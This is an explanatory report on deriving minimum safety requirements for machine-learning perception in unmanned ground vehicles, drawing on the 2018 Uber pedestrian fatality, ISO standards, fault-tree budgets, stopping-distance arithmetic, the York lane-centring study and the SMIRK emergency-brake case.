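# Minimum Safety Requirements for Machine Learning in Unmanned Ground Vehicles

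## Unmanned ground vehicles, learned components and safety goals

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle that operates with no person aboard. Remote operators steer some UGVs, while others navigate on their own. Many UGVs now use machine learning (ML) components, which are software trained on examples instead of programmed with explicit rules, to recognise their surroundings and sometimes to choose what to do next. An ML component can be wrong about the scene even when every sensor, cable and processor works, and a vehicle that acts on the mistake can kill someone. Safety requirements for ML components, set before the vehicle enters service, limit how wrong a model may be and how often.

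### The vehicles and the missing driver

Unmanned ground vehicles include yard tractors that move trailers around freight depots, farm machines that work fields, mine trucks that haul ore along private roads, and military carriers that bring supplies forward across varied terrain. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a primer from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes machines from handheld to tank-sized, on wheels, tracks or legs. It excludes driverless cars because their purpose is to carry passengers. This report includes them because they can travel empty, their passengers do not drive, and most of the published safety engineering is about them.

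Taking people out of the vehicle removes some dangers. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA for the UK transport department, lists hazards for passenger and goods versions of low-speed automated vehicles. Passengers falling when the vehicle brakes sharply or getting caught in its doors are listed only for the passenger version. Collisions and falling loads remain hazards for the goods version.

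An unmanned vehicle also has no driver to take the wheel when something goes wrong, a safeguard that older safety methods take for granted. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, includes an assessment of how easily a driver could control the situation after a failure. HORIBA MIRA concludes that this "driver-in-the-loop" thinking needs adapting for automated driving. A remote operator may fill part of the gap, but sees the scene through the vehicle's own sensors, over a data link that, as UNIDIR points out, an attacker can jam. Losing the driver probably matters more off the road. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes human operators as very good at adapting to unforeseen events, which are frequent in off-road work.

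### One pedestrian through the chain

The software of a self-driving vehicle usually works as a chain of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, with a safety operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed public account of how the car's software handled her at each stage of that chain.

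*Sensing* measures the vehicle's surroundings. The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph.

*Perception* turns measurements into objects with labels. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and alternated between those two labels for about a second. It labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but then changed that label too.

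*Prediction* estimates where each object will go. The unstable labels caused errors here because the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It often treated an object with a new label and no history as stationary. When a label held for long enough, the system assumed that the pedestrian was travelling along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle would. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

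*Planning* chooses a manoeuvre. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency response because it worried about violent braking for hazards that were not there. It had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the system would not brake that hard just to soften a crash it could not avoid.

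*Control* moves the brakes and the steering. It began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

By the NTSB's figures, the delay left the car too little distance to stop. It was about 50 metres away with 2.6 seconds left, which was enough, but only about 22 metres away with 1.2 seconds left, when it needed at least 27 to stop at its braking cap. The operator was looking down at her phone. Had she been watching the road, she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An unmanned vehicle has no operator aboard to intervene.

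Learned models can sit anywhere in this chain. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* divides the work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. It says ML is most likely to be used in understanding and deciding, which correspond to perception, prediction and planning. Ordinary code surrounds the models and can lessen or worsen the effects of their errors. The one-second pause in Tempe, for example, came from a rule that engineers had chosen.

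### Hazards, goals and tolerable risk

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from the behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of driving too close to the vehicle ahead. A missed detection therefore causes a hazard when the vehicle drives on as if the road were clear, but is not a hazard in itself.

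A safety goal is a top-level requirement to prevent a hazard or reduce its risk. It applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. Uber limited its tests in Tempe to mapped, non-highway routes and speeds up to 45 mph. It tested in any light and in most weather, but not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within those limits, on a dry road under street lamps.

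No vehicle is free of risk, so a goal also needs some idea of how much is tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO calls it unreasonable when society would judge it unacceptable in the context. A developer can express the limit as a rate, such as one accident in so many kilometres. HORIBA MIRA argues against a single figure for "safe enough". Risk varies with speed, weather, road and traffic, and no developer can show an accident rate before the vehicles are running in numbers. It points instead to several established principles:

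- Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer weighs each remaining risk against the resources needed to reduce it.
- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", asks that a new system be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces.
- A positive risk balance asks for an overall improvement, and accepts that some people may face more risk than before.

Comparisons of this kind need a baseline. National accident statistics provide one for cars, but there is no obvious equivalent for a military carrier crossing open country.

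Engineers derive safety goals from a hazard analysis, which they carry out before they build the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how this is usually done. The team lists what could go wrong and why, rates how likely and how serious each outcome is, decides on safeguards, and writes requirements that tests can check. HORIBA MIRA's analysis ends in three top-level goals: do not cause collisions, avoid collisions, and protect everyone in and near the vehicle. The summary of the same document states the second goal more narrowly, as "avoid foreseeable collisions".

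An analysis done in advance can only cover what somebody thought of. Read literally, the goal "do not cause collisions" covered the woman in Tempe, but a gap arose when engineers turned goals into functions. The system did not assume a destination for pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

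Longer lists help, but they do not close the gap. The National Academies describe many of the places where such systems work as open worlds, in which new kinds of object appear even inside the ODD. A vehicle there has to detect novelty, which it does imperfectly, and its makers have to keep collecting data and retraining. ISO 21448 accordingly has one clause for known scenarios and another for estimating the risk that remains from unknown ones. Developers can make that estimate from long test drives, but they cannot write a specific requirement against a hazard that nobody has identified. Unidentified hazards are likely to account for more of the risk off-road. Fraunhofer IESE finds that even simple off-road settings produce so many combinations of conditions that the rules for an ODD become unmanageable.

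### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Broken cables and programming bugs are faults. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what a function can do even when it works as built. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. Nothing has failed, but the system's accuracy was too low for the circumstances. ISO calls those circumstances the triggering condition.

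ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, and its introduction singles out functions that use machine learning. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but separates the two because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the function itself is adequate. The Uber car reported no sensor or system failure on its fatal trip, so perfect compliance with ISO 26262 would not have saved the pedestrian.

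Both standards apply to series-production road vehicles. ISO 21448 also covers remote operation where it can create a hazard, for example when a control room supports a driverless car. Farm machines and mine trucks fall under general machinery standards such as ISO 12100 and ISO 13849, and in Europe under the EU Machinery Regulation. Their developers can still apply the reasoning of ISO 21448, as Fraunhofer IESE does in proposing checks on sensor data quality for off-road machines. ISO/PAS 8800 now specifically addresses the learned components of road vehicles.

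### Why a learned model resists specification

Conventional safety engineering assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component must do. They then check the design against that specification, and the code against the design. Salay and Czarnecki give the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" as an example where this assumption fails. The distance is easy to specify, but nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

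Pedestrians are hard to define with explicit rules. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule excludes a person in a wheelchair. A rule that pedestrians are under eight feet tall doesn't distinguish them from most dustbins. To apply the rule about limbs, a computer processing pixels would also need definitions of "leg" and "arm".

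Developers use machine learning for tasks they can illustrate with examples but cannot adequately define. The examples then serve as the specification, but they are a poor substitute because a specification applies to every possible input, whereas a training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. The labels are also inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81% of the time.

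Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 becomes unusable without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. The share is about half, even if engineers can interpret how the model works. They usually cannot do so for a neural network, and that alone rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods.

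One way to avoid the definition problem is to set a simpler requirement, such as "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which engineers can specify and program using lidar, radar and signal processing. This is also stricter than requiring pedestrian detection, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki would prohibit ML wherever ordinary programming can meet the requirement acceptably. The simpler requirement works for a yard tractor on bare concrete, where stopping for every obstacle is acceptable. It works much less well in a field or a forest, where a vehicle that stops for every bush it could drive over will get little done. A vehicle there has to identify what is in front of it, so engineers again have to define the objects it must recognize.

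That leaves partial specification, in which engineers write down the properties they can state exactly and add requirements on the data. One such property is that a pedestrian must still be classified as a pedestrian when the image shifts one pixel to the right. Seven years after Salay and Czarnecki's report, Shahbeigi and Hawkins still consider this the workable approach, and still find it hard to say how much partial specification is enough.

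### What "minimum" means

A minimum safety requirement is a threshold that the ML component must reach for the safety goal to hold. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method developed at the University of York, calls for a clear link between every such requirement and a safety outcome. The requirements must always cover performance (how often the model is right) and robustness (whether it stays right as conditions vary). A good average score on a public benchmark counts only if it measures the outputs on which safety depends. Those outputs vary by vehicle. If a vehicle brakes for any object in its path, only the object's position matters, and a wrong label does no harm. In Uber's car, the label determined the object's predicted path, so a requirement on position alone would not have covered the problem.

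Reaching the threshold does not make the vehicle safe. If Uber had required its car to detect anything on the road at least four seconds before reaching it, the car that crashed in Tempe would have passed with 1.6 seconds to spare. The threshold also does not carry over from one vehicle to another. A yard tractor at walking pace needs far less warning than a car at 45 mph, and a threshold that was adequate with an alert driver aboard may be too low without one.

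## From a safety goal to a number for the perception model

A safety goal describes the vehicle, but the people who train a perception model need a target they can measure on images. To derive that target, engineers need a tolerable rate of harm, the share of that rate allotted to perception, and the vehicle's speed, reaction time and braking deceleration. Few published examples cover the whole derivation. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that derives ML requirements traceably from system requirements. The most complete attempts concern a taxiing aircraft, a car in a small German city and a car on a US highway.

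### Dividing up the tolerable rate

Engineers usually use a fault tree to divide up a tolerable rate. They put the unwanted event, such as "vehicle hits a person", at the top and its possible causes underneath, then break those causes down until they reach single components. If any one cause is enough, the branches meet in an OR gate, and their probabilities approximately add when they are all small. If several causes must occur together, the branches meet in an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

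Suppose a depot tolerates one collision with a person per million hours from a driverless yard tractor, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The engineers might allow 2 × 10⁻⁷ each for the brakes, the computers and planning, and the remaining 4 × 10⁻⁷ for perception. If they add a separate laser scanner that stops the tractor by itself and misses one person in a hundred, the camera model can fail a hundred times as often, at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, without changing the total. This works only if the scanner's misses are independent of the camera's. Dust or heavy rain can blind both at once, and then the scanner reduces the risk by much less than a factor of a hundred.

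Engineers can use a fault tree to check that the shares add up, but they have to choose the shares themselves. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) describes this step as relying on the tree's logic and "various heuristics".

Putting a learned model into the tree departs from aviation practice, which keeps software out because software does not fail at random. A trained network doesn't either, since it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai justifies including the model by arguing that images arrive with certain frequencies, so the wrong answers do too. The model's failure probability is then the summed probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. This probability depends on both the model and the place where it is used. If a tractor moves from a depot where everybody wears high-visibility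 jackets to one where nobody does, the model's failure probability may change even though the software stays the same.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) divide the budget by hazard instead of by component. For each hazardous situation, they multiply three probabilities: that the vehicle gets into the situation, that perception then fails badly enough to matter, and that a crash follows. The sum of these products, plus a remainder for unidentified situations, must stay within the total budget. For cars, they suggest basing the remainder on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers do, and an off-road developer is unlikely to find a comparable list.

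In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), researchers at City St George's, University of London, and Intel instead start from the probabilities of various malfunctions and estimate the probability of an accident over a period such as 1,000 hours of driving. Engineers can then see how reliable each function has to be.

### How far ahead the model has to see

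The budget limits how often perception may fail, and the vehicle's speed and brakes determine how early it must detect a person. A vehicle moving at speed v travels v × t metres during its reaction time t, then v² / (2a) metres while braking at deceleration a. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², it needs 2.5 + 4.2, or about 6.7 metres, to stop. A model that first detects a person at 6 metres is too late, even if its recall on a test set is high.

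Latency here is the time from light reaching the camera to the brakes taking hold, including the model's computing time and any wait for later images to confirm a detection. During Uber's one-second pause in Tempe, the car travelled almost 20 metres at 44 mph. If the 5 m/s vehicle depends on a remote operator and the whole loop takes 1.5 seconds, it needs 11.7 metres to stop instead of 6.7. Speed matters more than latency because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s, with the original latency and brakes, the stopping distance more than triples to 21.7 metres. A wet slope that halves the available braking raises the 5 m/s distance to 10.8 metres, so an off-road vehicle needs either a detection range long enough for its worst ground or a speed limit that changes with the ground.

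For cross-country driving, the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) tied perception performance to the size of obstacle a vehicle must avoid at a given speed, and to the distance at which it must detect the obstacle to stop or turn. Doubling the distance halves a rock's height in the image but shrinks a ditch to roughly a quarter, because the camera also sees the ditch at a flatter angle. A single detection range for all "obstacles" therefore obscures how much harder ditches are to detect at a distance.

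A longer detection range doesn't help when somebody steps out three metres ahead. The vehicle in the example would hit that person at 4.7 m/s, barely below its original speed. The standards body ASTM publishes a test for unmanned industrial vehicles, F3265-17, in which an object appears in the vehicle's path within the stop-detect range of its safety sensors. The tester measures how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses. This is a requirement on the brakes and latency as much as on perception, and a developer needs it in addition to the detection range.

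### From a distance to a miss rate per image

A model that can detect a person from farther than the minimum distance has several chances to do so. If the camera on the 5 m/s vehicle can make out a person at 10 metres, the vehicle has 3.3 metres to spare, which it covers in two thirds of a second. At ten images a second, that gives the model six chances.

Pai works through this calculation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The aircraft moves at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², so stopping takes about 66 metres. The system must be able to detect signs from 85 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds at top speed, and the design provides 12 images in which to find the sign.

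The fault tree limits the learned component to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. Pai has the software confirm a sign when the model finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the software misses a sign when the model misses it in 7 or more. If misses are independent and equally likely in each image, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the component stays within the limit as long as the model misses the sign in no more than about 12.4% of images. Pai rounds this down to 10%, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At 10%, the chance of 7 or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000.

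The binomial model assumes that the 12 images are independent trials, so a vote over them appears to turn a modest recall target of 0.9 into near certainty. The images are not independent, because twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light with the same mud on it. Pai acknowledges this, and argues that the model may still define the requirement as long as nobody uses it to verify the finished system.

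This defence seems to overrate the per-image number. Suppose a model detects nine out of ten signs in every image they appear in and never detects the tenth. Its miss rate per image is exactly 10%, so it passes the per-image requirement, but it misses one whole sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai keeps the requirement on whole signs and wants it tested on realistic, correlated images, which would catch this model.

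### Errors that persist

Salay and colleagues face the same difficulty with a car approaching a stopped vehicle in a city. Their detector processes lidar data at ten frames a second, and a separate program, the tracker, remembers objects between frames. The tracker drops the stopped vehicle after 9 missed frames in a row. The team used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or 5 more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of as many as 55 during the approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same two counts and treats a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest.

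In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. The team raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, which gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for 14 or more misses in one approach. In crowded scenes, the probability was 2.06 × 10⁻³, even though the measured miss rate was slightly lower, because there were only 67 frames and the allowance for sampling error was therefore large. This shortage of crowded frames accounts for almost nine tenths of the combined risk.

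The team's final bound for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that is about 0.008 per hour, or one crash in 125 hours of driving. Comparing the per-frame figure with rates in other safety work without checking the units can make the hazard look smaller than it is. The real rate should be lower than the bound, because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that every approach with 14 misses ends in a crash.

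These calculations again assume that frames fail independently. Salay and colleagues consider that reasonable for typical cars but wrong for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the same 6.7% miss rate per frame came entirely from unusual vehicles that the detector missed in every frame, the probability of a dangerous run of misses would be 0.067 per approach, nearly 6,000 times the published figure.

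Experiments support this. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests in which an automated vehicle followed another vehicle with modelled perception errors. Collisions became rarer as the share of successful detections rose, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the automated vehicle could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle only a small part of the time. A requirement that limits only the average miss rate therefore leaves out the length of the gaps, which mattered more in these tests.

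### The York lane-centring study

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) build persistence into the requirement from the start. Their example is a car that keeps itself in the middle of a highway lane. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker works out how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

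The derivation goes down through four levels:

1. The system must keep the car inside the safe drivable area in all conditions of the ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. Perception must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When it loses sight of the markings, it may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.
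3. The ML component inherits the 0.66-metre tolerance, along with limits on false markings, missed markings and long runs without a detection.
4. The model must reach an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995, and its correctly detected markings must be close enough to their true positions.

Perception thus receives almost half of the whole system's budget. The team based the split on data from *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023). The 0.66 metres comes from the geometry of the car and the lane. A centred car has 0.95 metres free on each side, so a 0.66-metre error still leaves it between the lines.

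The study later converts the 0.94 seconds to 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. A limit in frames has to change with the frame rate, because 143 frames would last over 14 seconds on the lidar system of Salay and colleagues, which runs at ten frames a second.

At the third level, the team decided what counts as an error. It set a minimum marking length of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and flakes of old paint, and expects to refine that value after testing. It also ranked the errors by danger. An invented marking, a missed marking, or a false marking closer to the car than the real one can make the car leave its lane, while a false marking farther away is less dangerous.

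#### The template

Conventional requirements leave out most of this. The team's one-sentence example requires the detector to report the positions of any visible markings to the tracker. Nobody could test a learned model against it, because it specifies no accuracy, no tolerance for the occasional wrong frame and no limit on how long an error may last. Shahbeigi and colleagues replace it with a template of eight fields. The right-hand column below gives the values from the lane example.

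| Field | What the engineer writes there | Lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement holds | Highway, sunny weather |
| Condition | The circumstances that bring it into force | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Error in sideways position |
| Relation | The comparison with the threshold | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The threshold | 0.66 m |
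| Input number | The run of inputs over which to judge | More than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often a violation is tolerable | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold, given the uncertainty in it | For instance, at least 90% of the time |

The input number is the most useful addition because it distinguishes a single bad frame, which is harmless, from a second and a half of bad frames. The confidence field is the least developed, and the team leaves it to later work. The context field lets engineers start with one part of the ODD, a "partial operational domain", and add others until they have covered the whole ODD.

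### Testing the arithmetic

The step from the component to the model produces the numbers an ML developer would work to, and it is the weakest part of the chain.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors can persist. Where particular inputs make the model fail every time, they require developers to eliminate the failure rather than assign it a probability. For the cases in between, they assume that the probability of an error rises by a factor of 1.05 with each frame in a run of errors. They require the probability of a full run of 143 errors to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973.

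The figure of 0.027 does follow if the first frame has error probability p, each later frame's value is 1.05 times the one before, and the product covers all 143 frames. But starting from 0.027, the values pass 1 after about 74 frames and reach about 27 at the last, so they can't all be probabilities. Each value above 1 makes the product larger, so p has to be much smaller to compensate.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the growth ought to stop there. With that correction the limit rises to about 0.24. Other assumptions about how errors hang together give other limits for the same target:

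| How errors relate from frame to frame | Highest tolerable error rate per frame | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing by 1.05 per frame, without a cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| Growing by 1.05 per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| One error persists for all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

If errors are independent from frame to frame, a model that is wrong 86% of the time would pass, because 143 errors in a row would still be extremely rare. If one error starts a run that never ends, almost no error is tolerable. The safety goal, car and lane are the same in every row of the table, so the required accuracy depends almost entirely on how errors cluster, and no measurement in the study supports the factor of 1.05.

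The target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also hard to trace. Perception's share was 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the study does not explain how it arrives at the smaller number or what period that number covers. If it covers one stretch of 143 frames, of which there are about 2,500 in an hour, the hourly probability is around 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, some 300 times perception's share.

The team limits runs without any detection to fewer than 94 frames and derives a maximum of 0.798 for the share of frames in which the model reports no marking. Raising 0.798 to the 94th power gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this limit treats the frames as independent, unlike the 143-frame calculation. The growth rule from that calculation, again without a cap, would have given about 0.083. The team then combines 0.798 with 0.027, two limits that rest on different assumptions, to obtain its thresholds for recall and precision.

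Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a required accuracy of 0.973 but set the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the derived value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but give no calculation for the difference. Relaxing the requirement can be sensible, since a tracker smooths over many errors. But without the calculation, nobody can check whether 0.889 is enough, or whether 0.85 would also have been enough.

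The accuracy requirement of 0.889 never excludes a model that meets the other two, because any model with a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 has an accuracy above 0.905. The recall and precision requirements also don't keep the error rate below 0.027. On a highway with markings in nearly every image, a model with a recall of 0.91 is wrong about 9% of the time.

The position requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected markings to less than 0.66 metres, but mean squared error should be in square metres. If the team meant a typical error of 0.66 metres, the limit should be about 0.44 square metres. If it meant 0.66 square metres, the typical error could reach 0.81 metres, which exceeds the tolerance the requirement is supposed to protect. A limit on the average is also a poor substitute for a limit on the maximum, because many small errors can hide a few large ones.

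### How much weight the numbers can bear

Shahbeigi and colleagues call their guidance preliminary and leave the full derivations to a later paper, so some of these gaps may close. They already explain well which quantities matter. A reader can trace the 0.66 metre limit on the model's sideways error back to the width of the lane, and can see which numbers to recalculate if the car or the lane changes. That makes the limit more useful than a benchmark score that no one has connected to a hazard.

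The derivation cannot justify 0.889, 0.910 or 0.995 as minimum values for a safe vehicle. A different and equally plausible assumption about persistence moves the answer by orders of magnitude, and only data from the model in its own surroundings can settle which assumption is right. A developer would do better to keep the requirement on runs of frames as the binding one, and test it on continuous recordings. The per-frame figures can then serve as a cheap first filter: a model that fails them needs more work, and a model that passes has earned the longer test. (Even the longer test has limits, since showing a rate like 10⁻⁸ per hour directly would take an impractical number of hours.)

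For an off-road unmanned vehicle, the mechanical half of the method still works with new inputs. A field robot that follows crop rows has a row width instead of a lane width, and it moves more slowly, so it has more time per metre. The statistical half has to be redone from scratch, because a row of stunted plants or a long patch of shadow may confuse the model for as long as the vehicle is beside it. At walking pace that can be many seconds, and no driver is present to notice the drift.

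### Components that never get a number

Engineers derive a number this way only for perception components already judged to matter for safety. In the car industry, that judgment often comes from ISO 26262, under which engineers rate each hazard for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards that fall below A are labelled QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

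Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a learned component with a QM label can still create hazards. They consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, it offers the feature on a road the feature cannot handle. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

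The team rates this hazard S2 (severe injuries), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable). Under ISO 26262 these ratings give QM, on the reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is meant to be used. Under ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate without being broken, the same severity and controllability call for an assessment of the remaining risk. Requiring an assessment seems right, because the rating assumes that the driver will correct the mistake, but the mistake is what persuades the driver to let go. This argument about procedure does not show how often such modules cause harm, and the team assumes for the sake of the example that the remaining risk is too high.

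The rating changes when there is no driver. The ISO 26262 table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce assigns level A to the same severity and exposure when the hazard is C3, meaning difficult or impossible to control. If the situation is common instead of rare, the level rises to C. A company buying a perception module for a driverless yard tractor should therefore not accept a QM label that the supplier obtained for a car with a driver.

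The team then writes sample requirements for the module as a proof of concept. One requires at least 99% of its decisions about whether the car is on a suitable road to be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours of continuous operation. Another requires the module to update its confidence at least five times a second. If it also makes decisions at that rate, it will make 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 false ones.

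## Setting and testing limits on missed detections and false alarms

If an emergency brake needs less evidence to stop, it will hit fewer people but stop more often for things that are not there, so developers have to limit missed detections and false alarms together. The most openly documented example is SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake for pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) traced two hazards to ten requirements and then to test results, and published the code and 185 gigabytes of images.

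SMIRK's detector is a small, dated neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, and a newer one would make different errors. But the team published enough detail for outsiders to check its calculations, and some of the results do not support its conclusion that the system met every requirement.

### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK controls only the brakes of a simulated car and leaves the rest to a driver. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids its use in real vehicles and left compliance with ISO 26262 out of the project.

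The team kept the ODD small enough to document in full. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, always upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The car brakes only after a series of checks:

1. Radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision on the assumption that car and object keep moving as they are. The later checks run only if this time is under four seconds.
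2. The detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
3. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the contents of the box to about 3% of their original size and then rebuilds them. It rebuilds pictures like its training images well and other pictures badly, so a large error suggests that the object is not a pedestrian.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
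5. The car brakes at full force.

Every check after the radar can only cancel the braking. The car brakes wrongly only if all the checks fail together, but it misses a person if any one check wrongly rejects the detection. Adding a check therefore leads to fewer false alarms and more misses.

### Two hazards and ten requirements

The team's hazard analysis identified two hazards: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake, or it brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The system's top-level safety requirement covers both by requiring SMIRK to brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian.

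The four-second trigger comes from an earlier research system, and the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's test car, it needs 27 metres to stop. That leaves 51 metres, or 26 images at ten per second, to detect a person standing in the road.

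An early trigger also causes false alarms. A real pedestrian may walk up to the kerb and stop, so a car that brakes at full force four seconds ahead will often brake unnecessarily. SMIRK's pedestrians never change speed or direction, so this cannot happen in the simulation, and no requirement limits it.

Six requirements concern performance. Four of them limit detection errors, and the table gives their limits along with the results of the final test.

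| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

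SMIRK easily met the other two performance requirements. It must place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It must also process at least ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each, and the slowest took 51.6 milliseconds.

SMIRK must meet four robustness requirements within 50 metres. It must perform as required in every situation in the ODD, and must identify people regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. The team added the size and appearance requirements after a formal inspection of the draft requirements.

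### What the 208,884 images contain

The simulator had eight human figures and five plain shapes to represent non-human objects. The team trained the networks on three of the figures and a cylinder, and kept a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final test. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the model ran that test.

Keeping whole figures back was sound, because the test then measured how the model handles people who were not in its training data. But the 208,884 images are much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from so many images, because they show only three figures, the camera stood still, and little changed in the background except the clouds.

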